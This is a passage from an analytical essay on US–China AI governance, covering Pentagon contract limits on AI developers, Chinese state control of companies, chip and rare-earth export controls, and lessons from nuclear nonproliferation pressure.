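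The weapons clause depends on what Pentagon policy requires. The current directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not necessarily mean a person approves each attack. If a later secretary loosened the directive, the contract's limit would loosen too. The surveillance clause is stronger because it specifies what it forbids, but someone would still have to show that the surveillance was intentional.

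OpenAI can probably see more of how its models are used than Anthropic could. It said that its models would run only on cloud servers, behind safety software that it controls, and that employees with security clearances would stay involved. Amodei called this software "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which Lin's order quotes. He was a rival who had just lost the business, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. Software that blocks a request can also do more than a written promise.

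OpenAI would be in a difficult position if its safety layer blocked something the Pentagon wanted. The appeals court counted Claude's refusals as evidence of a security risk, and a court could treat blocks by OpenAI's safety layer the same way. Bot Mutiny quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, on the choice Anthropic's replacement would face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". OpenAI may have the right to end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, but doing so could expose it to the treatment Anthropic received for refusing.

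### How the Chinese state directs its companies

Chinese companies have less protection from their government than American companies have from theirs. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know about it. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must also hand over data that the police or security agencies need for national security. American agencies can compel companies to hand over data too, but a company can challenge the demand before a judge who might rule against the government, whereas Chinese judges answer to the Communist Party.

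China's armed forces also have a policy, called military-civil fusion, for drawing on private industry. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he took charge of a new commission to carry it out. The aim is for the army to use civilian research and products, including AI, and for companies to benefit from military research. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), think American officials exaggerate when they describe the policy, as they often do, as if every Chinese laboratory already worked for the army. China needed the policy partly because its army had long bought from state-owned arms makers and found it hard to work with anyone else.

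Companies sometimes refuse to do what the state wants. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent would not give their customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. They could hold out for a while because the government also wanted other things from them, such as growth and jobs. The following year, regulators halted a record $37 billion share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. They then made Ant restructure, including the business that assessed customers' credit, and Ant did not sue.

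No Chinese AI company is known to have made a public refusal like Anthropic's. Chinese companies may agree with their army, they may object in private, or the army may not have needed to ask. The third is likely for developers who publish their models, because the army can use published weights without the developer's agreement. Early versions of DeepSeek's licence banned military use, but the licence it adopted in 2025 lets anyone use its models for any purpose, and Reuters later found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek's models.

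### What a company's limit is worth to a rival

A company's own limit can still prevent harm, but it is not a national commitment, and Chinese officials would be unwise to treat it as one. Before February 2026, officials who wanted to know whether American drones would always wait for human approval could have read Anthropic's terms and learned that one supplier required it. A month later, the Pentagon had begun to remove that supplier. An American could infer even less about China's policy from a Chinese company's terms.

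The value of a limit to a rival therefore depends mostly on who can remove it.

| Form of the limit | Who can remove it | What a rival can count on |
|---|---|---|
| A company's terms of use | The company, under pressure or for profit | Almost nothing |
| A clause in a military contract | The two parties, often in secret | Little, since the army can also change supplier |
| A defence ministry's policy | The minister | A public statement of intent |
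| A national law | The legislature | In a democracy, usually some months of open debate before it changes |
| A treaty | A party that withdraws | Notice, and its own release from the limit |

The differences are smaller in China, where the Party leadership controls the companies, the ministry and the legislature. Washington would learn more from a Chinese law than from a company's terms, but less than Beijing would learn from an American law.

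The same reasoning applies to limits on development. When Altman promises that OpenAI would slow its work again, Beijing has to consider whether the White House would let the company do so. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a president who thought a pause was helping China might at least try to overrule the company, though it is unclear whether courts would allow that use of the law. The government can also push companies toward restrictions, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models. A government with that much power over its developers can more easily carry out a treaty, but it can also more easily disregard promises the developers made without one.

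### American controls on chips

The main American pressure on China is Washington's refusal to sell it the best AI chips. The Biden administration began the controls in October 2022 and extended them several times. Trump has been less consistent. In 2025 his administration blocked a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, and then allowed its sale in return for 15% of the revenue. It later agreed to sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share. These deals made it harder to argue that the controls were purely about safety, because giving the US government a share of the revenue doesn't make the chips less useful to the Chinese army.

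The restrictions of November 2026 closed a gap in earlier rules: a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres anywhere now need an American licence to receive advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the customer is a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company.

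The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the United States thinks chips may pass from there to China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for a licence to buy chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can buy without one. Governments that worry about a few countries controlling AI will notice this difference.

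The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also led the AI talks with China. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. American officials may have seen no contradiction, since they were closing a loophole in an old policy. But Chinese officials could naturally have concluded that the person offering to discuss AI safety was also in charge of limiting China's AI.

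Domestic politics may explain the timing better than the summit does. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes a divided administration and growing public attention to how the Commerce Department handles chip sales. Since 2024, American investigators had been looking at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought many Nvidia chips, as part of an inquiry into the diversion of chips to China. But Chinese negotiators can see a decision's effect more clearly than the reasons for it.

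### China's controls on minerals and AI

China can also exert pressure through rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electric motors, weapons and chipmaking equipment. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Some car factories abroad had to stop production within weeks.

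In October 2025 China added five more rare-earth metals to its export controls and announced that it would also control goods made in other countries if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Officials would review exports case by case if the buyer wanted them for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. This closely followed the method of the United States, which has long applied its chip rules to foreign products made with American technology.

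Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff in response. Three weeks later he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a recent rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies. Pressure from both sides produced this bargain, but each gave up only a means of pressure, and neither accepted a limit on its own AI.

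On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI in a draft list of 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies that publish their models would get simpler licensing. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

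Both governments are building legal powers to stop AI from leaving their countries. Their rules are converging somewhat, partly through imitation, but neither set limits what developers may build at home. The Chinese draft might help to enforce a future agreement against publishing dangerous models, because Beijing would already have a licensing office and a list. As written, however, the draft is meant to make publication easier.

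### Pressure on allies

The United States also presses its allies to sell less to China. From 2018 American officials urged the Netherlands to stop ASML from shipping its most advanced chipmaking machines there, and ASML has never received a licence to ship them. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments also restricted exports of some less advanced equipment. The United States had strong leverage over the Netherlands, because ASML's machines contain American parts and the country depends on American protection through NATO. The Dutch government also had its own worries about China, which may be why the controls have lasted.

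The United States has also asked other countries to place fewer rules on American AI companies. Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. It is hard to say how much American pressure contributed, because dozens of European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, had asked for a two-year delay that summer, and the technical standards were late. The rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which come closer to limiting frontier AI, had taken effect in August as planned.

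If European governments come to think that American pressure determines their rules, they will have another reason to want strategic autonomy in AI, which means building more AI. American officials are also asking allies to restrict what China can buy, for the sake of security, and to loosen safety requirements for American companies, a combination that looks odd from Beijing.

### When pressure produces lasting limits

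All this suggests that state pressure hinders shared limits, but it can also spread them. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons gave up the idea partly because a superpower pressured them.

| Target | What the stronger power withheld or threatened to withhold | What the target got for complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | American protection and loans for reactors | Protection continued | It cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium and has no bomb |
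| Taiwan, 1977 and 1988 | American protection and reactor fuel | Support continued | It stopped, restarted in secret, stopped again and has no bomb |
| China, 1959 | Soviet help with building a bomb | Nothing that could replace a bomb | It tested its own in 1964 |
| Pakistan, from 1979 | American aid | Aid, but no guarantee against India | It built a bomb |
| Iran, 2015 | Oil sales and access to banks | Relief from sanctions | It kept to the limits until a year after the United States left the deal in 2018 |

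South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their survival. By agreeing not to build nuclear weapons, they kept American protection, which was more valuable to them than a bomb and which Washington had every reason to keep providing. Even so, the United States had to stop Taiwan's weapons work twice, so the limit lasted only because the Americans kept watching.

China had less to lose when Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his promise of a sample bomb in June 1959, partly to help his test-ban talks with the West. Chinese scientists carried on alone and code-named their first bomb 596, after the year and month of his refusal. Pakistan, too, faced an enemy too dangerous for American aid to protect it from, and the United States resumed the aid once it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

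Under pressure from sanctions, Iran accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief, and international inspectors repeatedly found that it was complying. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. The limits then failed because the United States was no longer keeping its side: Iran began to exceed them a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the agreed 3.67%.

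Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that lists of sanctions cases make pressure look weaker than it is. Countries that depend on the United States and expect sanctions mostly never start a weapons programme, so nobody records a success. Those that start anyway tend to be the ones with the least to lose, and sanctions against them then visibly fail. The same may be true of AI. A country such as Singapore might never consider training a forbidden model if it expected to lose its supply of chips.

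China is harder to pressure than any country that gave in. It doesn't rely on the United States for protection, it can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, and it has faced such pressure before, from the Soviet Union. But it badly wants advanced chips, which it can't yet make in quantity and which Washington could let it buy.

Whether Beijing would accept a limit on training in exchange for unrestricted access to American chips depends on how far it trusts the offer. Suppose it values the access at 10 and the harm from the limit at 6. If it is 70% sure that Washington would keep selling, the offer is worth 7 and it should accept. Now suppose Washington tightens its controls to increase its leverage. Access becomes scarcer and its value rises to 11, but Beijing is now only 50% sure that Washington would ever ease the controls. The offer is then worth 5.5, and Beijing should refuse.

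Beijing currently has no such offer. The November announcement explained the new rule but didn't say what China could do to have it lifted, whereas South Korea knew in 1975 exactly what it had to cancel. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, they give it no reason to accept a limit and a strong reason to make its own chips. That suits an American government whose aim is to stay ahead, but it means the controls are not leading China to restrain its AI development.

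Washington could offer chips in return for inspections. It could, for instance, license a fixed number of chips for Chinese data centres that admit inspectors, and raise the number each year that the inspections work. China would then have more to lose by cheating as the number grew. American officials would have good reason to keep the numbers small at first because, as in Gan's model, more Chinese chips would mean less time to respond to cheating.
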